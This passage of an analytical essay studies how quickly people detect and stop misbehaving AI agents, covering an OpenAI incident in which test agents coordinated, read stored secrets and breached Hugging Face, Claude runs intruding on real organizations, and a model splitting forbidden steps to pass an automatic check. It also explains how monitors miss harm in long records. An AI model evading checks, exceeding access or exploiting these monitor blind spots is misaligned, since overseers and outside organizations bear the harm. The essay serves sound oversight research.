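| Detecting | About two weeks, until a team noticed in late May | Eight days, until the alert on July 19 |
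| Deciding | Nearly eight weeks, until staff began ending the tests on July 19 | Five and a half hours |
| Stopping | Until July 20, when OpenAI had blocked all new ExploitGym tests | The same |

Counting from the breach, OpenAI failed mainly at detection. Hugging Face had ended the intrusion six days before OpenAI's alert, so a quicker response on July 19 would not have protected Hugging Face. To prevent the breach, OpenAI would have had to act on one of the first three warnings or notice the renewed activity after July 7. Those warnings came about six weeks, two weeks and six days before the breach, leaving ample time to stop a test.

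Even the last row of the table is optimistic, because finding every copy of a model is much harder than blocking one test. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with that family of models by July 23, then found another version still running on July 29.

### Why the early warnings failed

Two groups of OpenAI staff spotted the activity, one in late May and the other on June 27, though Jackson and Ford (2026) write in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that the company missed several chances to spot it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders of the July 5 response did not know about the agents' messages or understand their significance, so they repaired the service and let the tests restart without dealing with the agents' habit of working together. This resembles the failure at Citigroup, where a covering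 team received the alerts but didn't pass them on.

The advice of June 27 turned out badly, but it was understandable. A test of hacking skill will produce activity that looks like hacking, so once the responders had connected the alert to such a test, they had an innocent explanation for it. They still needed to check whether the agents were attacking only what the test allowed, but an on-call engineer may not know enough about the test to tell.

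Slow human reactions therefore weren't the main cause of the delay, and a faster alarm with the same information might have led to the same advice. OpenAI concedes in its summary that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while the technical report, published the same day, says only that they "could have".

OpenAI also missed some of what happened because of a decision it had made. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted by The Straits Times, says that two employees warned top executives about security months before the breach. They worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could come out on time. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning and used them on many training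 runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the breach.

Nobody acted on the warnings at Knight Capital either, but staff there generally didn't read them. OpenAI's executives answered the employees' emails and its engineers investigated the alerts, so the OpenAI case gives more reason to doubt that better alarms will be enough.

The July 19 alert had a different problem: it came at about 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Two hours and 40 minutes later, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. Staff began stopping the tests almost three hours after that. With the same delay after an alert, the database agent would make about 400,000 changes before staff began to stop it.

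### What the training record showed

After the incident, OpenAI searched the records of a training run that had contributed to the model mainly responsible. During the run, the overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing restricted data, rose sharply. Agents also probed their surroundings for weaknesses more often as training went on.

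This was drift, and a chart of the overall rate would have missed it. Li's experiments showed the same problem when quality fell for only one topic. A separate chart for serious cases might have warned OpenAI before anyone had to interpret a strange message, but someone would have had to define "serious" in advance. OpenAI did so only after it knew what the agents had gone on to do, and it had tuned its monitors to find this behavior. The finding also comes from a single training run, and these cases were rare throughout. The information was in the records, but a team without hindsight might not have found it.

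### Anthropic's search of old tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude, its AI model, could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on July 23 and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, when it found records suggesting that Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems.

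Almost all of Anthropic's delay was therefore in detecting the incidents. It took between 12 and 16 weeks to notice the earliest one, depending on when in April it happened, and then less than a day to decide to stop the tests and do so. It stopped them on suspicion, before it had identified all three incidents.

This doesn't show that Anthropic makes decisions better than OpenAI. Anthropic's reviewers had just read about the Hugging Face breach and were looking for something similar, while OpenAI's on-call staff had no such example in June. All three intrusions were also already over when Anthropic stopped the tests, so the stop did little to limit ongoing harm.

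The records were available all along. Anthropic writes that it or its testing partner could have reviewed them more thoroughly, and that real-time monitoring would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Occasional spot checks would probably not have been enough, because the three incidents involved only six runs, and a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4 percent chance of including any of them. Reading all the records by hand was also impractical, so software presumably did most of the searching.

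Anthropic also could not rely on the victims to warn it. It notified the three organizations on July 27, and neither of the two it reached had noticed the intrusion.

The fastest outside response in Anthropic's account was automatic. In one incident, Claude put a harmful software package on a public website, and it ran on 15 real systems in about an hour before the site's security system removed it. In another, the model concluded that its target was real and stopped by itself, but in the third, an older model recognized the same thing and continued. Anthropic rightly warns against drawing strong conclusions from three cases.

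### The 30-minute rules

OpenAI announced new rules on August 18, 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Its monitors must now cover all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all tests in which tools are used by a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the breach. The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it covers.

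OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects something concerning. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Because of the second period in the new rule, staff who are unsure must stop the test. On June 27 the test went on because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. If the rule had applied to the July 19 alert, staff would have had to pause the tests by 12:33, five hours before they began stopping them and more than two hours before agents read the stored secrets.

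But the rule might not have changed the decision of June 27. The responders had established that the alert was real and thought it harmless. If staff can call such an alert false because a hacking test naturally looks like hacking, the test will continue as before. OpenAI says it is writing a list of behaviors that require escalation, including unauthorized coordination between agents and attempts to get around boundaries. It also promises clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. A rule that named these behaviors would have made the June advice much harder to give, and the July 7 restart would have needed explicit approval.

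An AI agent can also do a lot in thirty minutes. The first period starts only when the monitor detects something, so it doesn't limit how long a problem can go undetected. Even if the monitor detects a problem immediately, notification and the decision can take an hour, and the package in Anthropic's incident was online for only about that long. The database agent could make 72,700 changes in that hour plus the 35 seconds OpenAI's Control Room takes to halt the model.

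An hour's delay matters even more if the trouble spreads, because the harm then grows faster than the delay, as it does with drift. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that more than 50 agents joined the messaging within a few hours of the first message on July 8, and about 1,200 had joined by July 13.

How well the rule works also depends on how many false alarms there are. Suppose the system pages staff 20 times a day about harmless activity, and they can prove it harmless within half an hour in 19 cases. They would still have to pause harmless activity once a day. People under pressure to finish a test would be tempted to clear alarms on weak evidence, and frequent pages would then cause the same fatigue as frequent approval requests.

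A commenter on the METR investigation's page on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, raises a related worry. One employee may have to handle alarms from hundreds or thousands of agents and rely on AI-written summaries of their actions. The agents could be working together without any single agent's record showing it. The employee could receive a correct alarm and still not understand it within 30 minutes. Even then, the rule provides a safe response, which is to pause.

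To rely less on people to stop a test, OpenAI is working on a system that ends the test if the staff it pages don't respond within a short time. OpenAI eventually wants shutdown to be fully automatic in severe cases.

### Would the new monitoring have prevented the breach?

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have caught the relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents often wrote down what they were doing in plain words. After seeing the others' messages, one agent reasoned that this was "clearly infrastructure hacking" and that it should not take part. A statement like that is much harder to explain away than an alert about network activity. OpenAI also found that auto-review, the system that checks Codex's requests, would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions.

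However, OpenAI made the claim after it knew what the agents had done, and it had used that knowledge to improve its monitors' ability to find this type of behavior in old records. If the current system benefits from the same changes, OpenAI has tested it on a case that helped to shape it. The system may do worse on agents that misbehave in a new way. OpenAI also gave no false alarm rate, which matters because a monitor that paged staff every hour would also have given them more than a day's warning.

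Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) gives a further objection, that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its real goals. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki replied that the company designs its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions in that reasoning. The July agents mostly didn't hide theirs, so the incident provides little evidence of how well the monitors would work on agents that did.

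Even if the claim is correct, the new system would only page people, who would still have to call a stop. The June 27 alert gave OpenAI two weeks' warning. The new system would have given it less, perhaps one to two and a half days, because the agents didn't start exchanging messages again until July 8. It would have helped only by giving a clearer alarm and a rule about pausing. OpenAI can use old records to test the alarm, but not to test whether tired staff would follow the rule on a weekend before a release.

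Nobody outside the company seems to have checked the claim. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the agents' behavior. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, its investigation and its planned remedies. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says the team did not see OpenAI's report before it came out and did not try to confirm it. Their assessment is good evidence of how the agents behaved between July 7 and 13, but it doesn't show how well people responded to the warnings in May and June, or whether they would respond better now.

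Critics on LessWrong objected to the narrow scope and to OpenAI's right to redact the findings. One wanted the kind of access that US transport accident investigators have. METR took no payment but accepted free computing credits. It reported that, apart from what the text notes, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

### Drills

Two incidents can't show how often warnings work. Both came to light because something went wrong, and what is known about them comes mainly from the companies' own accounts. If staff at either company have stopped an agent in time on another occasion, outsiders may never have heard about it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has counted 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. METR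 wants companies to track such incidents systematically and let outside researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. This would produce better evidence about failures, but companies would still learn only after a failure had happened.

Unannounced drills would be quicker. OpenAI plans automated probes that regularly test whether its controls and detectors work. A drill would test the people as well. An outside evaluator could have an agent misbehave in a sealed copy of the company's systems, without telling the on-call staff, and record three times:

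- from the agent's first forbidden action to the first alarm
- from the alarm to the decision to pause
- from the decision until the last copy of the agent has stopped

Some drills should be as ambiguous as the alert of June 27, with an innocent explanation readily available. Others should involve unusual but harmless activity, because otherwise a team could get a perfect score by pausing everything. The evaluator should choose when the drills take place, since the alerts of June 27, July 5 and July 19 all fell on weekends. Some drills should also test cases where one team has noticed something that another team needs to know, or where a release is due that week.

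A few successful drills wouldn't show that staff can reliably stop the agent in time. If they succeeded in all of 20 drills, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Bringing that limit below 5 percent would take 59 successes in a row, or more than a year of weekly drills. Staff may also learn to recognize drills, and some might then dismiss a real alarm as another drill. The evaluator would have to keep changing the scenarios, and staff would have to treat every alarm as real until they had paused the agent.

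Published times from such drills could settle much of the disagreement. If alarms usually came too late but staff then paused the agents promptly, companies should spend on monitors and wider coverage. If the alarms came in time and people still hesitated, better monitors would help little. The evaluator could then repeat the drills with a system that pauses the agent automatically and leaves staff to decide only whether to restart it. If that prevented much more of the simulated damage without too many needless pauses, companies should stop relying on staff to decide when to pause an agent.

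## Whether monitors can follow agents that work for hours or days

A system that pauses an agent automatically still depends on the alarm that triggers it, and long runs make alarms less reliable for reasons unrelated to speed. Suppose an agent makes one change a minute instead of 20 a second. A monitor, or even a patient person, could examine each change before the next one. But the agent makes 10,080 changes in a week, and one of Friday's might be wrong only because of something the user said on Monday.

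A long run can therefore go wrong even when no step looks bad by itself. The agent may also lose its early instructions, as Summer Yue's email agent apparently did when it compressed its session. Eventually the record becomes too long for a monitor to read reliably.

### How long agents run unattended

Claude Code typically works for less than a minute at a time, but its longest stretches grew quickly in late 2025, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The length that only one stretch in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to more than 45 minutes in about three months, ending in early January 2026. It rose smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, so part of the increase probably came from users trusting the agent with bigger jobs. After mid-January, this length fell somewhat.

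Those figures are almost a year old and come from sessions in which a user was available to answer questions. Agents working alone can run for much longer. *Building to the Test* (2026) reports that Claude took 17 to 27 minutes on a coding job when it had no automatic test of its work, and 65 to 221 minutes when it had one. The longer runs took 212 to 968 turns (single responses from the model). OpenAI describes runs of "hours, days, or even weeks", and Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) is a guide to agents that run indefinitely across many sessions.

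Agents also finish more long jobs without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that, in October 2026, agents completed without human intervention 35 percent of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13 percent in March. An agent may need much less time than a person for these tasks, but the amount of work to oversee is growing. By mid-August, OpenAI's research teams were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*.

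### Goal drift

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents keep to a goal over a long run. The researchers had four AI models manage a simulated investment fund. Each agent received a goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund, and then traded for 30 simulated quarters. News articles and emails from investors pushed it toward a competing goal, such as profit, but never ordered it to switch. The researchers ran each test 20 times.

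They measured drift by comparing each run with one that had no such pressure. If an agent put 80 percent of its budget into suitable stocks without pressure and 60 percent with it, the drift was 0.2. When the instructions only stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 if the goal was low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 if it was profit. Telling the agents to completely ignore the competing goal removed nearly all of the drift.

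In a harder test, the agents had instructions to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. The longer the first phase lasted, the more they drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, some with a first phase of more than 90,000 tokens.

The agents failed to sell the stocks left over from the first phase more often than they bought new ones of the wrong kind. A monitor that checks each action would have nothing to flag when an agent fails to sell, because failing to act leaves nothing in the log.

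To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instruction could not explain much of it. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that agents tend to continue whatever pattern their own record contains. The researchers consider the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

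Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the pressure test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All of them kept to the goal for 30 quarters, apart from minor fluctuations. But when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the right goal across the takeover tests. In the longest of these tests, most of the other models invested new money correctly but kept the unsuitable stocks they had inherited. Each result comes from ten runs, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier. Preliminary tests in a simulated emergency room also suggested that the effect depends heavily on the setting.

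A company could ask a long-running agent to restate its goal every day. In the 2025 experiments, the agents that drifted most also tended to state the wrong goal at the end. But many of the agents that Menon and colleagues tested identified the right goal and still failed to follow it, so a correct answer would not be very reassuring.

These results also suggest that replacing a struggling agent with a stronger model may not help if the new model reads the old record. The company could give it a shortened record instead, but that can also hurt performance. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested agents on tasks of 2 to 32 steps, where later steps depended on earlier ones. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36 percent with the full record and about 50 percent with a shortened one. At those rates, an agent that succeeded 90 percent of the time at 2 steps would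 succeed 61 percent of the time at 32 steps with the full record and 36 percent with the shortened one. Adding filler made success less likely overall but didn't make it fall significantly faster with more steps, which fits the earlier finding that length alone is not the main problem for agents.

### How length affects a monitor

Long text causes trouble for monitors, and the trouble can start well below the maximum length a model accepts. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines a model's effective context length as the largest amount of text at which it still does a particular job reliably enough. A model might accept 128,000 tokens and find a single fact among them, but fail at a much shorter length when it has to connect facts from several files. Monitors usually have to make such connections to judge an agent's trajectory.

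In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) had seven AI monitors compare pairs of agent records that ranged from 2 to 64 turns. Two monitors that were nearly perfect on short records lost up to 39 percentage points on longer ones, leaving them barely better than chance. The other five held steady or improved by up to nine points. The average declined smoothly, but no individual monitor followed that pattern. Scores on short records didn't predict which two would fail, so a company has to test its own monitor on long records. Xu used artificial records and older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so the share that failed may not apply to current models. Even the longest records had less than a third as many turns as the shortest of Claude's coding runs with an automatic test.

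Records of coding agents' work often exceed 500,000 tokens, but the standard tests of monitors rarely go beyond 100,000, according to Martin and Roger in *Classifier Context Rot*. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 25 hours to read 500,000 tokens. Martin and Roger tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as monitors on records containing a harmful action. The monitors missed the harmful actions 2 to 30 times as often when 800,000 tokens of harmless activity came before these records.

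The monitors did worst when the harm was in the middle of a long record. Giving them more time to reason usually helped, and so did running them at several points during the session, when the harmful action was still recent. Inserting reminders of what to look for helped with obvious harm but not with subtler cases. The harmful behavior occupied only a short section of every record in *Classifier Context Rot*. Harm spread over a whole session could be harder to notice, but the experiments didn't test that.

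In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) found that length can also make monitors suspicious of harmless work. They had seven Claude models rate records of bank transfers from 1 (not suspicious) to 5. Each harmful record had a harmless version that was identical except for the violation. With short records, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the harmful ones moderately higher ratings on average. Beyond 50,000 tokens, the difference almost disappeared. At that length, any alarm threshold that catches the harmful records will also flag about as many harmless ones.

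Both results could come from monitors losing the ability to tell harmful records from harmless ones. Martin and Roger set their monitors to raise few false alarms, so a monitor with this weakness would mostly miss harm. Yang and colleagues recorded the actual ratings, which revealed the unwarranted suspicion. However, their long records were partly artificial, and they had only 20 for each combination of length and position.

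### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model designed to work alone for very long periods, when used by employees, often kept looking for ways around restrictions that would usually have stopped earlier models. In one case it spent an hour doing so and then published results it had been told to share only inside the company. In another it got past an automatic check by splitting a forbidden step into parts that looked acceptable separately. OpenAI's tests before deployment had not revealed this behavior, and the company paused access to the model.

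OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests. It also found that its models were worse at retaining instructions on long runs and trained the new model to do better. The main addition was a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it grows, checking for signs that the model is bypassing a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to let the work continue. Because repeated attempts to get around a restriction are a warning sign, a monitor like this could have had most of an hour to interrupt the first incident. But the user may need to understand hours of work to judge the alarm, so OpenAI also made long sessions easier to inspect.

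To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the actions they missed to be low severity. OpenAI then restored limited access.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. OpenAI graded its own results and did not publish the number of cases or the share the monitor caught. The incidents had also helped shape the safeguards, and the model may not have misbehaved the same way in replays. Even if the set had included ten serious cases and the monitor had caught them all, the true miss rate for such cases could be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Some of the misses may also have been minor only by luck. In one, the model issued a command that would have stopped every program it had permission to stop, but the command timed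 out before it ran.

On July 20, 2026, OpenAI added that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access. The next day, it disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The two statements are compatible because the break-in came from tests that OpenAI's monitors did not cover, and even a monitor that reads long runs well can't protect runs that the company hasn't connected it to.

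### Ways to read a long record

Suppose an agent pays a company's bills. On Monday the finance director tells it to ask before paying any new supplier more than $10,000 in total. The agent adds a new supplier that day and pays it $4,000 on Tuesday, $4,000 on Wednesday and $4,000 on Friday, among hundreds of ordinary payments. Friday's payment breaks the rule, but it looks just like the other two. Four common kinds of monitor could all miss it:

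| Design | What the monitor has on Friday | Why it may miss the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Reading everything | The instruction and all three payments, far apart in a long record | It may not connect them |
| Sliding window | The last day of activity | The instruction and the earlier payments are outside the window |
| Summaries of summaries | A note that the agent made routine payments all week | The total for each supplier is gone |
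| Running suspicion score | A score near zero | No single payment looked suspicious |

Reading the whole record keeps all the evidence but can take a lot of compute. If the week's record has 1,000 actions of 600 tokens each, reading it once takes 600,000 tokens. A monitor that reread the record so far after every action would read about 300 million. Checking after every 50 actions would reduce this to 6.3 million, but the agent could take up to 49 more actions after a problem before the next check. Each check also adds a chance of a false alarm, so the company should set the threshold for a whole run rather than a single check, as the E-valuator method does.

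A sliding window costs less to run and keeps each reading short enough for the monitor to handle well. The company can repeat the original instructions at the top of every window so that the monitor always has the finance director's rule, but it would still not have the earlier payments.

Summaries cover the whole run at a modest cost. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) found that summarizing in stages made monitors better at recognizing harmful tasks, especially when the monitor was a stronger model. The monitors typically succeeded on 65 to 85 percent of the tasks, and the researchers considered them too unreliable to use alone.

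A summary can easily lose important details. To study how agents changed during training, *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarized records of about 50,000 tokens in about 10,000 tokens each, then condensed each group of 36 summaries into a single summary of 10,000 tokens. That left fewer than 280 tokens, or roughly 200 words, for each original record. This may be enough to show a broad trend, but it would probably leave out a single $4,000 payment. The agent also shouldn't write the summaries that its monitor reads, because an agent that has misunderstood its task will probably describe its work as if it were correct.

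A running score suits an agent that keeps doing slightly odd things, like OpenAI's model looking for a way around a restriction. If each failed attempt adds half a point and the alarm sounds at ten, the monitor will interrupt the agent at the twentieth attempt. However, a harmless run of 1,000 actions would also set off the alarm if its actions averaged 0.02 points each. The company therefore has to subtract the normal amount of suspicion as the run goes on, much as CUSUM subtracts the normal number of errors. It should also save the reasons for each addition, since the person who gets the alarm can learn very little from a score of ten.

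Yang and colleagues propose having one AI model compile a ledger of relevant facts from the record, such as who received each payment, without judging them. A second model sees only the ledger and applies the rules. In records of more than 50,000 tokens, this restored a difference of more than 1.5 points between harmful and harmless records for most types of violation. In the example, the ledger would list the three payments next to each other, and the second model would only have to add them up.

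Someone must decide in advance what the ledger should contain, though, and Yang and colleagues wrote separate instructions for each type of violation. When an agent split a large payment into smaller ones, the neutral ledger sometimes made the pattern look so ordinary that the second model gave it a low rating. The weakest model gained little from the ledger on the more complex problems.

The company doesn't need an AI monitor to enforce the finance director's rule. Its payment software can add up the payments to each new supplier and block the third one, just as a broker's software blocks an order that would exceed a customer's limit. A ledger is more useful for rules that ordinary software can't check, such as an instruction to pay only for work that a manager has confirmed by email.

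### A benchmark for long records

A benchmark could show which of these designs works best and how long a run each can follow. It should use real agent runs lasting from ten minutes to several days and place the same harmful behavior in records of different lengths, so that the effect of length isn't confused with how hard the behavior is to detect. Each harmful record should also have a nearly identical harmless version. In the payment example, the harmless version could set the finance director's limit at $15,000, which would make the same three payments acceptable. The harm should be a single bad action in some cases, spread over the whole run in others, and a failure to act in the rest, like the stocks that agents forgot to sell.

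The monitors should receive each record as it grows, as they would in use. The benchmark can then count how many actions the agent takes between when the evidence first becomes sufficient and when the monitor raises the alarm. It should report false alarms per day of agent work, because a monitor that wrongly flags 1 percent of ten-minute records may interrupt a week-long run many times. All the designs should also have the same amount of compute, or a monitor that reads everything could score best just by using more.

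The benchmark would need about 1,400 records. Reliably distinguishing a monitor that catches 95 percent of harmful records from one that catches 85 percent takes about 140 harmful records at each length, and the benchmark would have five lengths and a harmless twin for each harmful record. An outside organization should keep the records secret so that developers can't tune their monitors to them. It should also judge how serious the misses are without knowing whose monitor made them.

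If a monitor caught as much in week-long records as in ten-minute ones, companies would have a much better case for letting agents work unattended for days. If its performance dropped sharply after, say, six hours, companies could end each run before then and have a person review the work before starting another. If no monitor design caught harm spread over many steps, even in short runs, shortening the runs would not be enough, and companies would have to limit what an agent can do in total.

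## Whether a harmful slow change can be told from ordinary variation

Even a monitor that could follow one agent for a week would miss a change that takes a year and appears only across thousands of runs. Methods such as CUSUM can detect such a change if people have a reliable baseline and enough results to test. But results also vary for harmless reasons. Gas prices follow the price of oil, flu comes and goes, and a hospital's patients differ from month to month. Researchers have studied several automated systems that ran for months or years under such conditions, so we can check how long each problem went unnoticed and whether anyone could have found it sooner.

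### Gas prices in Germany

Software that learns to set prices became widely available to German gas stations in 2017. Developers say most buyers let such software run without human intervention, according to *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023). Some economists feared that rival programs would learn to keep prices high without any agreement between their owners. To check whether this had happened, Assad, Clark and colleagues studied prices at stations across the country from 2016 to 2018 (*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, 2021).

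No public record showed which stations used the software, so the researchers inferred it from how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to a rival. For each of these three measures, they found the week with the sharpest break between earlier and later behavior. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of the breaks fell within four weeks of each other. More than half of the adopters changed in the spring or summer of 2017, as the software was becoming available.

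Well-run stations might be more likely to buy the software and might also earn more without it, so simply comparing stations that adopted it with those that didn't could mislead. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted. A brand's headquarters can make adoption easier, but its decisions shouldn't depend on how well any one station is run.

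They then compared postal codes with exactly two stations. Where both had adopted the software, the average margin (the price minus taxes and the wholesale cost) rose by 3.2 cents a liter, or about 38 percent, relative to places where neither had. They found no clear change in the average margin where only one had adopted it, or at stations without a local competitor. If the software had raised margins only by predicting costs and demand better, stations without a local competitor should have gained too, so it probably weakened competition.

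The rise became clear only after about a year. It was 0.6 cents in the first six months after both stations adopted, which could easily be chance, then 1.2 cents in the next six months and 3.9 cents after that. Stations in these places also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, which makes undercutting pointless.

A driver had little chance of noticing the increase, because it was about the size of one ordinary price change. Stations that had begun changing prices more often did so about nine times a day, typically by almost 3 cents. The whole increase added roughly €1.60 to the cost of filling a 50-liter tank. Yet stations had been reporting their prices to a government office in real time since 2013, and the change in pricing habits was visible about a year before most of the rise in margins. A regulator could have used it to choose which places to watch. Instead,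 economists found the problem about three years after the software arrived.

The size of the increase is uncertain because only about 100 of the nearly 1,300 two-station markets ended up with two adopters. It could be less than 1 cent or more than 5. A 2020 draft by Assad and the same coauthors put the rise at 28 percent. Clark and Ershov give almost 40 percent for the final version, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), which used four habits and included places with three stations. The final version again found an increase only where every local station had adopted, so the main result has been more consistent than the estimates of the increase's size.

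The researchers never saw the software and had no direct evidence of illegal conduct. Clark and Ershov explain that even if the programs did learn to avoid competing, most competition laws wouldn't forbid it, because the owners never communicated. They suggest that regulators test pricing programs against simulated rivals and flag any that punish price cuts.

### Google Flu Trends

Google launched Flu Trends in 2008 to estimate current flu levels from people's searches. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already published figures based on doctor visits, but they came out about two weeks late.

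Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, found that Google Flu Trends' estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. The errors became widely known in February 2013, after about 18 months of overestimates, when *Nature* reported that Flu Trends' estimate of flu-related doctor visits was more than double the CDC's.

Google could have found Flu Trends' overestimates much sooner, because the CDC kept publishing the figures that Flu Trends was supposed to predict. If high and low estimates were equally likely, ten high ones in a row would happen by chance about once in 1,000 tries. Errors in flu estimates tend to persist from week to week, which makes such a run more likely than that, but a few months of high estimates should still have prompted an investigation.

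The cause was harder to establish. News coverage of a bad flu season may have led healthy people to search for symptoms. Google had also changed its search engine to suggest related searches and offer possible diagnoses for symptoms such as a cough. Lazer and colleagues thought these changes were the likelier cause, because the overestimates had lasted longer than one bad season.

Google could have reduced the errors without settling this. Lazer and colleagues showed that regularly recalibrating Flu Trends and combining it with the CDC's slightly old data gave much better estimates than either source alone. This moving baseline is safer than the insurance team's because it follows an outside measurement rather than the system's own recent results. Google stopped publishing its estimates in 2015.

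### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill. In 2018 Epic Systems, a company that sells patient-record software, released a model that calculates hospital patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported that the model would score a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it 76 to 83 percent of the time, where guessing would achieve 50 percent.

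Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. Their *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports that the model scored a stay with sepsis above one without it 63 percent of the time. It missed 67 percent of the 2,552 sepsis cases, even though it raised alerts in 18 percent of all stays. About one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

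The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* traces the tool's lower accuracy mainly to how Epic had defined sepsis. Epic used billing codes, which hospitals assign inconsistently, and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model was therefore learning to predict the cases that clinicians recognized, when they recognized them, although hospitals most need help with the cases clinicians miss.

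The poor performance of Epic's sepsis model in the Michigan study probably wasn't due to drift, since nothing in the study suggests that the model had ever worked well there. A control chart that used the model's first month as its baseline might therefore have shown nothing wrong for years. Hospitals could have checked the alerts against their own patients' diagnoses within months, but the Michigan result came three years after the model's release. Outside tests of the model ranged from slightly worse than guessing to as good as Epic had claimed, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

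In 2022, Epic released a revised version of its sepsis prediction model that hospitals can adjust to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. All four kept the old model running in the background, so the researchers could compare both versions on the same patients. The new version scored 82 to 92 percent and the old one 65 to 84 percent.

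The new version still raises many false alarms. When the researchers set it to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, 74 to 87 percent of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. The risk score cutoff for catching that many was 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's cutoff could miss far more cases than it expected. Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital test the model locally. According to Epic, more than 100 organizations were still using the original version in August 2025.

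In September 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI medical devices in everyday use and detect drift. The request created no new duties. The FDA also lets manufacturers get advance approval for planned updates if they describe how they will test them. This helps with intended changes, but a device's performance can drift without any update when the mix of patients changes.

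### Chatbots that changed

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. By OpenAI's account, its standard tests had looked good and people in a small trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers had said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead. It recognized the problem within two days and began restoring the old version on April 28. One likely cause was that OpenAI had started training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward flattery.

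OpenAI noticed quickly because the change was sudden and obvious to users. If the same change had been spread over ten updates, users might have had nothing so striking to complain about, and their ratings might have kept improving.

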